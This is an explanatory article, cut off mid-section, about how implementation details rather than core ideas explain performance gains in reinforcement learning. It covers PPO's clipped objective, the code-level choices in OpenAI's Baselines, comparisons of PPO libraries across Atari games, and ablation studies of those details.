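# Implementation details as the hidden source of gains in reinforcement learning and model training

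## Background: how PPO works and what its authors claimed

An implementation detail is any choice in a training method's code that affects training but is not part of the idea its inventors present as their contribution. These details matter because machine-learning researchers usually argue for a new method by showing that it scores higher than an older one on the same tasks, then crediting the gain to the new idea. But the two programs usually differ in other ways too. One may also rescale its inputs, choose its initial random weights differently, or lower its learning rate during training. Nobody can tell from the scores alone which of these differences produced the gain.

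The most closely studied case comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In 2017 a group at OpenAI published Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) as a simpler successor to Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a 2015 method with the same lead author, John Schulman. PPO outperformed TRPO, but *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) attributed most of the improvement to details in the code. The case still matters because PPO has become one of the most popular algorithms of its type, according to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024), and new methods, such as the one in *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), still start from the theory behind TRPO.

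### Policies, values and advantages

At each step $t$, a reinforcement-learning agent observes a state $s_t$ of its environment, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a numerical reward $r_t$. Its policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. In the methods discussed here, a neural network with parameters $\theta$ computes these probabilities, and learning adjusts $\theta$. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 that shrinks later rewards. Training aims to find a policy with the highest expected return.

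Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them. A simulated robot, for example, may fall several steps after a bad stride. Most methods therefore train a second network, the value network $V(s)$, to predict the future reward from a state. An action's advantage is how much better it did than that prediction. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of its Spinning Up course, defines the advantage exactly as $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking $a$ in $s$ and then following the policy.

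The agent does not know $Q$ and has to estimate the advantage from what happened. The simplest estimate looks one step ahead: $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. If the value network predicted 10, and the action brought a reward of 1 and led to a state worth 11, the estimate is +2 (ignoring the discount). PPO uses a longer-sighted version, generalized advantage estimation, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, reduced to a single formula:

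$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, balances errors from the value network against noise from the rewards. At 0, only the one-step estimate remains, which has little noise but is wrong whenever the value network is. At 1, the sum becomes the observed discounted return minus $V(s_t)$, so errors in the value network no longer bias the direction of learning, but the estimate includes the noise of every later reward. The 2017 experiments used $\lambda = 0.95$ and $\gamma = 0.99$.

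With advantages in hand, a policy gradient method adjusts the policy along

$$\hat{g} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\hat{A}_t \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right],$$

where $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ stands for the average over a batch of collected steps. A step in this direction makes actions with positive advantage more likely and actions with negative advantage less likely. The difficulty is the size of the step. The batch describes the behaviour of the policy that collected it, and it becomes a worse guide the further the policy moves. One small step per batch is safe and wasteful, since the agent must then collect fresh data. Many steps on the same batch often lead to "destructively large policy updates", as Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, put it.

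### From TRPO's constraint to PPO's clip

TRPO and PPO are two answers to the question of how far a policy may move on one batch. Both rest on the probability ratio

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\ \big/\ \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t),$$

which compares the probability the updated policy gives to an action with the probability it had when the agent took it. The ratio is 1 before the update begins; a ratio of 1.3 means that the action has become 30% more likely.

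Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, wrote the update as a maximization under a constraint:

$$\text{maximize } \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\right)\right] \le \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is a fixed limit, not the one-step estimate above. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The constraint defines a trust region, the neighbourhood of the old policy where the update is reliable. It is based on a proof that the new policy's true performance is at least the quantity being maximized minus a penalty proportional to the largest KL divergence in any state. Maximizing this difference can therefore never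 make the policy worse. The practical algorithm departs from the proof because the penalty that the theory recommends made the steps very small, so Schulman and colleagues replaced it with a hard limit. They also limited the average divergence, since the maximum over all states was impractical to handle. The limit helped in their tests, where TRPO learned hopping and walking gaits that moved forward and a comparison method with a fixed penalty never did.

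The price is complexity. Each TRPO update needs an approximate second-order calculation and a line search, and the method does not fit networks that share parameters between policy and value. PPO drops the constraint and alters the objective:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right].$$

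The clip function leaves the ratio unchanged if it is between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and otherwise returns the nearer limit. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

If a few gradient steps raise the ratio to 1.3 for the action in the earlier example, which has an advantage of +2, the unclipped term is 1.3 × 2 = 2.6 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The objective takes the minimum, 2.4. Raising the ratio to 1.4 would leave that value unchanged, so the gradient is zero and this action no longer contributes to the policy update. If the ratio instead falls to 0.7, the unclipped term is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 and the clipped term is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The minimum, 1.4, still depends on the ratio, so the gradient raises the action's probability again. For an advantage of −2, the objective is flat at a ratio of 0.7 and has a gradient at 1.3. Clipping therefore removes the incentive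 to keep moving the ratio in the direction that improves the objective, while still allowing the gradient to correct moves in the wrong direction.

However, clipping does not directly limit how far the policy moves. Even when the gradient for one action is zero, its ratio can still change, because the other actions in the batch keep changing the same network. OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a later chapter of the Spinning Up course, warns that the new policy can still end up too far from the old one and that different PPO programs use different tricks to prevent this. Two programs that use the same equation can therefore train differently. The course's own program, for example, stops updating the policy on a batch once the average KL divergence between the new and old policies passes a threshold.

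### What the 2017 paper claimed

Schulman and colleagues claimed that PPO matches TRPO's data efficiency and reliability without second-order optimization, and that it requires changing only a few lines of an ordinary policy gradient program. They tested it on tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and on old Atari console games. In the MuJoCo tasks, the agent controls the joints of a simulated body such as a hopper, a two-legged walker, a half cheetah or a humanoid. The reward in most of these tasks grows with forward speed. In the Atari games, the agent sees screen images, chooses among a small set of moves and collects points.

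*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* bases its case for clipping on an experiment on seven MuJoCo tasks that changed only the program's objective. Each version trained for a million timesteps with three random seeds per task, and its 21 runs were averaged on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Besides clipping, the experiment tested a KL penalty with a fixed weight $\beta$ and an adaptive penalty whose weight doubles after an update if the divergence is too far above a target and halves if it is too far below.

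| Objective | Settings tried | Average normalized score |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target = 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | β = 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |
| No clipping or penalty | none | −0.39 |

The last row is striking, though its score is below zero only because of one task, the half cheetah. The group searched over $\varepsilon$, $\beta$ and the KL target and held everything else fixed, including ten passes over each batch of data. With batches of 2,048 steps and minibatches of 64, that comes to 320 gradient steps per batch, and an unrestrained objective should go wrong under those conditions. The row is therefore good evidence that this program needed some restraint at these settings, but weak evidence about how an unclipped objective would do with gentler ones. Clipping scored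 0.82 against 0.74 for the best penalty, a smaller difference than the drop from raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.3, and the scores are reported without any measure of spread.

A separate experiment compared PPO with TRPO and four other methods on the same MuJoCo tasks, and PPO outperformed them on almost all of the tasks. This experiment compared whole programs, which the PPO paper calls "tuned implementations", and the earlier experiment did not include a TRPO variant. Engstrom and colleagues say it is widely believed that clipping explains PPO's lead over TRPO, but that belief combines the results of two experiments that did not test it.

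The claim for Atari was more modest. The group compared PPO with A2C, a simpler policy gradient method, and ACER, a more complicated one that reuses old experience, on 49 games with three runs each. By average reward over all of training, PPO won 30 games, ACER 18 and A2C one. By average reward over the last 100 episodes, ACER won 28 and PPO 19. The paper concluded that PPO learned from much less data than A2C and did about as well as ACER while being much simpler. In its announcement, OpenAI called PPO its default reinforcement-learning algorithm and released code for it in Baselines, its public library of implementations.

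### Three kinds of detail, and the words for testing them

That code adds to the equations above, and some of the additions are deliberate changes that the paper doesn't mention. For example, Adam, the optimizer that PPO uses, has a small constant called epsilon (unrelated to the clipping $\varepsilon$) that keeps it from dividing by numbers near zero. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization*, from the ICLR Blog Track, points out that PPO's code sets this constant to 0.00001, a value that isn't in the paper and can't be changed through the program's settings.

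The paper describes other choices as auxiliary. An appendix table of settings lists a learning rate and a clipping limit that both shrink steadily to zero over training in the Atari runs. Engstrom and colleagues use the term "code-level optimizations" for deliberate changes that the paper either omits or describes as auxiliary.

Their term leaves out effects that nobody chose, which come from libraries, defaults and number formats. Someone who rebuilds PPO from the paper without setting Adam's epsilon gets 0.00000001 in PyTorch and 0.0000001 in TensorFlow. A program that stores its numbers in 16 bits rounds them more coarsely than one that uses 32. The same blog post notes that Baselines and PyTorch seem to implement the same scheme for setting initial weights differently. Its writers expect no effect on performance, which is a reasonable guess, but they report no test of it. A careful reader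 can find auxiliary changes in the paper, or in the code if the paper omits them, but these unchosen effects may show only when the same program runs on a different library or machine.

Researchers need experiments to tell whether an implementation detail matters. Two changes are confounded when they happen together and their effects cannot be separated. Comparing PPO's program with TRPO's, for example, confounds clipping with every other difference between the programs. An ablation removes or switches off one component and reruns the experiment to see what changes. The unclipped row in the table shows the result of ablating clipping.

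A seed is the number that fixes a run's randomness, such as the initial weights and the sampled actions. Runs that differ only in seed show how much results vary by chance, and a gain smaller than that variation is weak evidence of improvement. The TRPO group ran each Atari game once and acknowledged that results varied substantially between runs, but did not have time to measure the variation.

Two choices interact when the effect of one depends on the setting of the other. In PPO, the effect of the clip depends on the number of gradient steps per batch. At the start of each update every probability ratio equals 1, so the clipped and unclipped objectives have the same gradient. A program that takes one gradient step per batch will therefore train identically with or without the clip, while one that takes 320 may depend on it heavily.

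## Comparing the code: what PPO's programs contain and how versions differ

PPO's equations specify the objective and the advantage estimate, but a working program also needs rules for scaling its inputs, setting its initial weights and limiting its updates. The ICLR Blog Track post takes these rules from the last version of OpenAI's Baselines code, dated January 2020, and links each one to the lines that implement it. Of its 37 details, 13 apply to every task, nine to Atari games and nine to robot control. The rest concern networks with memory and games that need several choices at once. Anyone can check the list against the code, but it is poor evidence of how much each rule contributes, because the post reproduces OpenAI's results instead of running ablations.

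### Rules for observations and rewards

In robot-control tasks, the program keeps a running mean $\mu$ and a running standard deviation $\sigma$ of the observations and gives the network

$$\tilde{s} = \text{clip}\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma},\,-10,\,10\right).$$

The post's text says the program divides by the variance. This must be a slip, because dividing by the variance would not put the inputs on a common scale. An input with a standard deviation of 5, for example, would end up with a standard deviation of 0.2. A programmer who worked from that sentence without opening the linked code would write a different program.

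Rewards get a different treatment. The program keeps a rolling discounted sum of the rewards and divides each new reward by the standard deviation of that sum:

$$R_t = \gamma R_{t-1} + r_t, \qquad \tilde{r}_t = \frac{r_t}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_t)}.$$

It then clips the result, usually to between −10 and 10. Suppose an agent receives rewards of 2, 3, 0 and 7. With $\gamma = 0.5$ to keep the arithmetic short (real runs use 0.99), the calculation goes as follows.

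| Step | Reward | Rolling sum | Standard deviation of the sums so far | Scaled reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 (no spread yet) | depends on a starting value |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 × 2 + 3 = 4 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 × 4 + 0 = 2 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.5 × 2 + 7 = 8 | 2.45 | 2.86 |

The rule never subtracts the mean, so a reward of zero stays zero and a penalty stays negative. If every reward in a task were 100 times larger, the standard deviation would also be 100 times larger and the scaled rewards would stay the same. But the scale drifts during a run, so the same reward can be scaled differently at different steps. The reward of 3 at step 2 is scaled to 3.0, while another 3 at step 5 would be scaled to 1.2, because the sums have spread out by then. The drift is largest early in the run, when each new sum changes the standard deviation the most.

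For Atari, the code replaces each reward with its sign, so a large bonus counts the same as a single point during training. It also treats the loss of one life as the end of an episode. Both rules change the score the program records, unless it logs the game's real score separately.

### Rules for the networks and the updates

Baselines sets each layer's initial weights to an orthogonal matrix, whose rows or columns are at right angles and equally long, so that the layer does not begin by stretching some inputs and shrinking others. It multiplies the matrix by $\sqrt{2}$ in hidden layers, by 1 in the value network's last layer and by 0.01 in the policy's last layer, and sets the biases to zero. The factor of 0.01 gives the untrained policy almost the same action probabilities in every state, so in a game with four moves, each starts at about 25%.

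The learning rate falls in a straight line to zero:

$$\alpha_t = \alpha_0\left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right),$$

where $T$ is the planned length of the run and $\alpha_0$ is 0.0003 for MuJoCo and 0.00025 for Atari. The planned length is therefore part of the method. After one million steps, a run planned for one million has a learning rate of zero, while a run planned for ten million still has 90% of its initial rate. Anyone who plots the two on the same axis is comparing two training procedures.

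Adam divides a running average of the gradient, $\hat{m}$, by the square root of a running average of its square, $\hat{v}$:

$$\Delta\theta = -\alpha\,\frac{\hat{m}}{\sqrt{\hat{v}}+\epsilon}.$$

Epsilon makes little difference when gradients are large. But for a weight with $\hat{m}$ and $\sqrt{\hat{v}}$ both near 0.00001, the Baselines value of 0.00001 halves the step, while PyTorch's default barely changes it. According to the post, Engstrom and colleagues used the PyTorch default, so even a careful study of PPO's details differed from Baselines in this setting.

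Before Adam takes its step, the program limits the gradient's length:

$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\left(1,\ \frac{0.5}{\lVert g \rVert}\right).$$

Here $g$ joins the gradients of the policy and value networks into one vector. If its length is 2, every entry shrinks to a quarter of its size. A large error in the value network can therefore shrink the policy's gradient, even when the two networks share no weights.

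The program also normalizes advantages within each minibatch, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If three actions in a tiny minibatch had advantages of 1, 2 and 3, their normalized values would be −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The update would then make the first action less likely, even though it did better than the value network predicted. If the shuffle had grouped it with worse actions, its normalized advantage might have stayed positive. The MuJoCo minibatches of 64 steps are large enough to reduce this effect but not remove it.

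The last of these rules borrows PPO's clip for the value network. Its loss is

$$L^V = \max\left[\left(V - V_{\text{targ}}\right)^2,\ \left(\text{clip}(V,\ V_{\text{old}}-\varepsilon,\ V_{\text{old}}+\varepsilon) - V_{\text{targ}}\right)^2\right],$$

where $V_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction before the update and $V_{\text{targ}}$ is the advantage estimate plus that old prediction. Take an old prediction of 10, a target of 12 and $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Once the new prediction rises past 10.2, the clipped error, $(10.2-12)^2 = 3.24$, is the larger of the two. It does not depend on $V$, so the gradient is zero and this state stops pushing the prediction towards its target. If the prediction falls to 9.5 instead, the unclipped error of 6.25 is larger and the gradient pulls it back.

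The policy clip limits a ratio of probabilities, which has no units, while the value clip limits a quantity measured in the units of reward. A value-clipping range of 0.2 is very tight if returns run to the thousands and has almost no effect if they stay below 0.1. Removing reward scaling while keeping value clipping therefore also changes the effect of the clipping, which is clear from the formulas without an experiment.

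### Three versions of OpenAI's own program

OpenAI (2017) opened the Baselines repository in May 2017 to give other researchers sound code to compare against. It said it was concerned that apparent advances might come from comparison with "buggy or untuned versions of existing algorithms". PPO's code followed on 20 July 2017 under the name pposgd. OpenAI then released a second version, PPO2, that used GPUs and ran about three times faster on Atari. The maintainers benchmarked PPO2 on MuJoCo in August 2018 and on Atari that October, and last changed the repository in January 2020.

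The ICLR Blog Track post collects scores for three stages of this history. Its writers ran the 2020 version themselves.

| Version | Breakout | Pong | BeamRider | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, from the PPO paper | 274.8 | 20.7 | 1,590 | about 2,250 | about 1,750 |
| 2018, from the Baselines documentation | 114.26 | 13.68 | 1,299 | 2,316 | 1,669 |
| 2020, run for the post | 409 ± 31 | 20.6 ± 0.4 | 2,628 ± 626 | 2,449 ± 596 | 2,149 ± 1,166 |

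On the two MuJoCo tasks, Hopper and HalfCheetah, the older versions' scores fall within the spread of the newest version's scores. The versions differ more on Atari, where the 2018 program scored less than a third as many points in Breakout as the 2020 program. The post concludes that the revisions affected performance, and that even the original implementation can give inconsistent results.

That conclusion is probably right, but the table isn't enough to establish it, because the three rows may differ in more than the code. The post gives step counts for most other libraries but not for the Baselines rows. Benchmark files named "atari10M" and "mujoco1M", in a copy of the repository on nbviewer, suggest that the 2018 scores used ten million steps on Atari and one million on MuJoCo. The paper also used the first version of the MuJoCo tasks, while the later rows used the second.

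The number of games played in parallel may also have lowered the 2018 scores, though the post does not test this. The 2020 code sets this number by default to the number of processors in the machine. The post calls that default strange and uses eight games, as in the paper. The program collects 128 steps from each game before an update, so ten million steps allow about 9,800 rounds of updates with eight games and about 1,200 with 64. The default settings therefore produce a different experiment on a large server than on a laptop.

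Scores from other libraries need the same care, because readers can attribute a difference to the code only if the programs ran under the same conditions. The table in the post lists 201 points in Breakout for the library RLlib after 25 million steps, and 398 for Stable-Baselines3 after 10 million. Tianshou, another library, reports the maximum average return that a run reached over 10 million steps, which can't be lower than the average at the end. The environment's version also matters. SLM Lab's *Atari Benchmark* warns that the newer Atari interface, which sometimes repeats the agent's previous action, is significantly harder than the one that older papers used.

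### TRPO and DDPG in three codebases each

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) did this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* for TRPO and Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), a method that reuses old experience and whose policy outputs one action instead of a distribution over actions. They ran TRPO from its original 2015 code, Baselines and the academic library rllab. For DDPG they used Baselines, rllab and the related rllabplusplus. They ran each program five times, with two million training steps per run. The table gives mean final returns and standard errors for their default network, which has two layers of 64 units.

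| Method | Codebase | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | original code | 2,674 ± 227 | 1,939 ± 140 |
| TRPO | rllab | 1,303 ± 89 | 834 ± 317 |
| TRPO | Baselines | 2,828 ± 70 | 205 ± 256 |
| DDPG | Baselines | 1,632 ± 459 | 4,198 ± 606 |
| DDPG | rllabplusplus | 593 ± 155 | 2,771 ± 535 |
| DDPG | rllab | 749 ± 271 | 1,573 ± 385 |

The Baselines version of TRPO had the highest mean of the three on Hopper and the lowest on HalfCheetah, where the original code scored about nine times as much. A hypothetical new method that scored 1,000 on HalfCheetah would beat the rllab and Baselines versions but lose badly to the original, so a paper could report success or failure depending on which version it used for comparison.

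Not all of these gaps come from hidden details. The rllab version of TRPO supported only a linear value function, not a value network, and Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that this may have changed its results. In a separate plot comparing TRPO codebases, they ran the original code and the rllab version with batches of 20,000 steps instead of their default of 5,000.

Five runs is also a small sample. Henderson and colleagues split ten TRPO runs of a single program on HalfCheetah into two groups of five, and the groups' learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), although only the random seeds differed. Chance could also produce a modest gap between two codebases. The gap between 1,939 and 205 is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is about six times its standard error.

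Their supplement shows how easily the unit of comparison can change. Over 500 iterations, TRPO from rllab averaged 3,576 on HalfCheetah and TRPO from Baselines averaged 1,046, both far above the numbers in the table. But the amount of experience in an iteration depends on the batch size, and the papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used TRPO batches of 5,000 to 25,000 steps.

### Differential testing: five PPO libraries on 56 games

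Software engineers call this kind of comparison differential testing. They give several implementations of the same specification the same input and examine where the outputs differ. The method doesn't require knowing the right answer, which suits reinforcement learning, where nobody can say in advance what score a correct PPO implementation should reach. But scores vary with the random seed, so a tester has to compare their distributions over several seeds.

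Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) applied it on a large scale in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*. They first searched the literature and found 23 papers that treated implementations of the same algorithm as equivalent, including one that used different PPO implementations for different settings in the same study. They then took PPO from Baselines, RLlib, Stable-Baselines3, Tianshou and CleanRL, set the hyperparameters to those of the 2017 paper, and trained each implementation five times on each of 56 Atari games, for a total of 1,400 runs. The whole study took about 10,000 GPU hours.

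Each run's score is its average over the last 100 training episodes, rescaled so that random play scores 0 and a professional human tester scores 1. Half of the runs from Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL and Baselines scored above 1, compared with fewer than 15% of those from RLlib and Tianshou.

Hundal and colleagues also estimated the probability that a run from one library would beat a run from another on a randomly chosen game. To call one library better, they required a 95% confidence interval that excluded 0.5 and reached above 0.75. Each of the three strong libraries met this test against both weak ones. The strong libraries were on a par with one another.

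Tianshou's developers traced its weak result to a misleading code example in their repository. Hundal and colleagues don't say what was misleading, but the per-game scores in their supplement strongly suggest that Tianshou's results counted each reward as one point, whatever its size. In games that mostly award points one at a time, Tianshou kept up with the best libraries: it scored 20.8 in Pong, 33.0 in Freeway and 89.6 in Boxing, where the others scored about 93. In Battle Zone, it scored 3.9 while the strong libraries scored around 20,000. In Bowling, a game of ten frames, it scored exactly 10.0 while they scored 49 to 60.

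Agents that played well would produce numbers like these if the program logged the training reward, clipped to its sign and counted per life, instead of the game's score. If so, much of Tianshou's shortfall was a measurement error. Tianshou's published Breakout score of about 400, compared with 20.4 in this test, also fits this explanation.

RLlib's result is harder to explain. It scored −19.9 in Pong, where −21 is the worst possible result, and its developers had not responded to the report. Hundal and colleagues followed each library's code examples closely, but they acknowledge that a configuration mistake of their own could have affected RLlib's results. The finding shows what can go wrong when a competent user sets up five libraries from their documentation, but it is weaker evidence of how well PPO can learn in those two libraries.

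### Nine games, and what explained three of them

The comparison among the three strong libraries is more informative because all of them clearly work. When Hundal and colleagues tested each game separately, the libraries differed significantly in nine of the 56. The researchers read the source code for inconsistencies, removed each one they found and ran the programs again.

One inconsistency that mattered was the limit on episode length. Baselines used an Atari interface from the library Gym, whose default allowed episodes of more than 108,000 frames. Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL used Gym's successor, Gymnasium, which stops episodes at 108,000 frames. The table shows the mean scores before and after Hundal and colleagues gave Baselines the same limit. The last column is the p-value for a difference among the three libraries after the change.

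| Game | Stable-Baselines3 | CleanRL | Baselines | Baselines with the limit | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 848,218 | 0.092 |
| Double Dunk | −2.7 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −3.0 | 0.107 |
| Tennis | −4.2 | −4.2 | −14.2 | −3.9 | 0.996 |
| Chopper Command | 5,519 | 6,057 | 841 | 914 | below 0.001 |
| Gopher | 1,521 | 4,946 | 4,752 | 5,086 | 0.006 |
| Krull | 10,370 | 9,589 | 9,536 | 9,654 | 0.036 |
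| Robotank | 19.8 | 9.5 | 13.9 | 12.7 | 0.013 |
| Video Pinball | 37,963 | 55,678 | 48,812 | 72,581 | 0.030 |
| Zaxxon | 10,241 | 5,548 | 6,025 | 6,686 | 0.008 |

The limit explains the differences in Atlantis, Double Dunk and Tennis. In Atlantis, Baselines had appeared more than twice as good as the other versions, but changing the limit removed the whole advantage. The limit is an environment setting, so reading PPO's learning code would not have revealed it.

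Two other inconsistencies turned out to be harmless. Baselines clips gradients with a TensorFlow function, while the other two programs use a PyTorch function that works differently. Baselines also averages gradients over several processes. Hundal and colleagues switched off clipping in all three programs, then averaging in Baselines, and the differences remained both times.

That left six games. Five of them have p-values between 0.006 and 0.036, and some of those differences may be noise, since a threshold of 0.05 would flag about three games out of 56 even if the libraries were identical. The difference in Chopper Command is not noise, because Baselines scored less than a sixth as much as Stable-Baselines3 there, with or without the limit. In Gopher and Zaxxon, Stable-Baselines3 is the library that differs from the others, so a fault in a single library can't explain all six games. After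 Hundal and colleagues reported the problem, the developers of Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL found two more inconsistencies, in the handling of timeouts and in value clipping, that could be responsible. The paper does not report a rerun with those corrected.

Researchers often save computation by testing on a small subset of Atari games that predicts the average over the full set. Hundal and colleagues note that the proposed subsets would have missed six of the nine differences found by testing on 56 games.

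### Can a change of library change a conclusion?

Score differences between libraries become a serious problem if they would also have changed researchers' conclusions. To test this, Hundal and colleagues repeated part of a 2017 study by Islam and colleagues, who had recommended settings for DDPG on HalfCheetah using an implementation other than the original. The repetition used DDPG from Stable-Baselines3, with five runs per setting.

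Two of the three conclusions changed in the repetition. Islam and colleagues had found that a network with layers of 400 and 300 units beat two smaller ones. In the repetition, it tied with a network of two 100-unit layers, and both beat the third. They had also found that unscaled rewards worked best, but the repetition found no difference between the three reward scales. A batch size of 128 still had an advantage.

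Hundal and colleagues describe the two changed outcomes as flipped. In both, a clear winner became a tie, and the recommended setting was still among the best. Anyone who followed the 2017 advice with the new library would have lost nothing, but they would have been wrong about why their results were good. The test covers one method on one task, so it shows that switching libraries can overturn a conclusion, but not how often this happens.

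In *How Stable are Baselines*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Janssens (2025) compared PPO, TD3 and SAC in Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL and TorchRL, with five runs per experiment. Even with the same hyperparameters, implementations of the same method could differ significantly. The ranking of the three methods mostly stayed the same across libraries, but not when each library ran with its own default settings, which is how many people use them.

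This is reassuring for a paper that takes all its methods from one library and gives them equal settings, but not for a paper that takes its own method from one codebase and the comparison method from another.

### Bugs, choices and inherited defaults

Differential testing shows that programs with the same name behave differently, but it usually can't identify which line is responsible. Hundal and colleagues found the cause in three of nine games, and only after reading the code and rerunning the experiments.

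A finer version of the same method can come closer to finding the line of code responsible for a difference. Hundal and colleagues note that comparing single functions takes less computation and narrows the search, although libraries divide their work so differently that many functions have no counterpart. The ICLR Blog Track post describes fixing every seed in its own program and in a reference program, then comparing observations, sampled actions and value predictions in turn until something failed to match, which uncovered a bug in the post's program.

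They also recommend a check that needs no second program. In the first minibatch of training on a new batch, every probability ratio should still equal 1. If any ratio differs, the program has failed to reconstruct the probabilities with which the agent chose its actions.

The line a tester finds may contain a bug, which makes a program do something its author did not intend. When OpenAI looked through ten popular reimplementations of reinforcement-learning algorithms, six had subtle bugs that a community member had found and the author had confirmed. Some ignored the gradient on certain examples, and one reported scores higher than the true result. OpenAI's own code also had a bug that gave green the wrong weight when converting the screen of the game Seaquest to greyscale, which erased the fish. These programs all trained and produced scores without crashing, so a reader who saw only the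 scores would have attributed the bugs' effects to the algorithm.

Sometimes ambiguous wording in a paper causes a bug. The paper on DQN, a method that learns the value of each move in Atari games, reports that it helped to clip "the error term" to between −1 and 1. A programmer can read this as clipping the loss, which makes the gradient zero where the error is largest, or as clipping the factor that multiplies the gradient. OpenAI explains that the second reading is correct and that at least one implementation performed poorly because its author chose the first.

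Value clipping, the 0.01 initialization scale on the last policy layer and the Adam epsilon are deliberate choices that another competent author might make differently. Hundal and colleagues found a similar case in a pilot study of five DQN programs. Stable-Baselines3 starts reducing the agent's rate of random exploration immediately, while Google's Dopamine library starts later. Neither is a mistake, but they produce differently shaped learning curves.

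The 108,000-frame limit fits neither description well. Hundal and colleagues believe that such inconsistencies are oversights, and the value probably came from whichever environment library the programmer had installed. The Atari code also includes a wrapper that presses the fire button at the start of certain games, and according to the post's anecdotal account, nobody at DeepMind or OpenAI knows where it came from.

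A MuJoCo or CartPole episode ends when the agent fails or when a time limit runs out. At a timeout, the agent would have gone on to earn more reward, so the program should add the value network's estimate of that reward. The Baselines code instead treats a timeout like a failure. The post calls this wrong but reproduces it to match OpenAI's results. The rule could reasonably be called a bug in Baselines and a deliberate choice in the post's program.

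Differential testing can also miss errors that implementations share. The PPO code in Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL was written to match the 2020 Baselines code closely, so their agreement with it is partly by design and doesn't rule out an error in all three.

Bugs and implementation choices should be separated because they call for different work. A bug has a correct fix, and OpenAI advises fixing bugs before tuning hyperparameters, since settings tuned around a bug may be wrong once it is fixed. For an implementation choice, there is no right answer to find in the code or the paper, so researchers have to run an ablation to measure its effect.

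## Controlled experiments: switching details on and off, and sampling them at random

Two studies from 2020 ran such ablations on PPO in the MuJoCo robot-control tasks. Engstrom and colleagues switched details on and off in both PPO and TRPO to find out how much of PPO's lead came from its clipped objective. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, drew settings for more than 50 choices at random and trained over 250,000 agents to find out which choices matter most. (On-policy methods, PPO among them, learn from experience that the current policy has just collected.)

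### Sixteen versions of PPO

Engstrom and colleagues counted nine additions in the Baselines PPO program: value clipping, reward scaling, orthogonal initialization with a different scale for each layer, a decaying learning rate, reward clipping, observation normalization, observation clipping, tanh activations and gradient clipping. They had enough compute to run a full factorial design, which tests every combination of details switched on or off, for only the first four. That took 2⁴ = 16 combinations, while all nine would have needed 512.

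For each combination, they trained PPO on Humanoid and Walker2d with five seeds at each of several learning rates, then kept the learning rate with the best average reward. That left 80 agents per task. They judged each detail by comparing the final rewards of the 40 agents that had it with those of the 40 that did not.

Testing every combination of the four details is better than removing one at a time from the finished program. Each detail is tested with all eight settings of the other three, so one that helps only alongside another can still show its effect. Each combination also gets its own learning rate, so a detail cannot look good merely because it suits the rate chosen for the full program.

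Reward scaling, learning-rate decay and initialization each had a significant effect, and the search reached its highest rewards only with all three. Value clipping is not listed with them. The results are histograms of rewards, so they don't show how many points each detail adds. The same five seeds were used to choose the learning rate and to produce the plotted scores, which inflates the scores of every combination a little, because some learning rates will have scored best by luck.

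### Four programs instead of two

The 16 combinations were all versions of PPO, so comparing them cannot establish whether the details explain PPO's lead over TRPO. Engstrom and colleagues therefore compared four programs: PPO and TRPO, each with and without the details. PPO without details keeps the clipped objective but uses the plain value loss, unscaled rewards, default initial weights and a fixed learning rate. TRPO with details uses PPO's additions and can also change its KL limit during training. Changing the limit replaces learning-rate decay, because TRPO's policy step has no learning rate.

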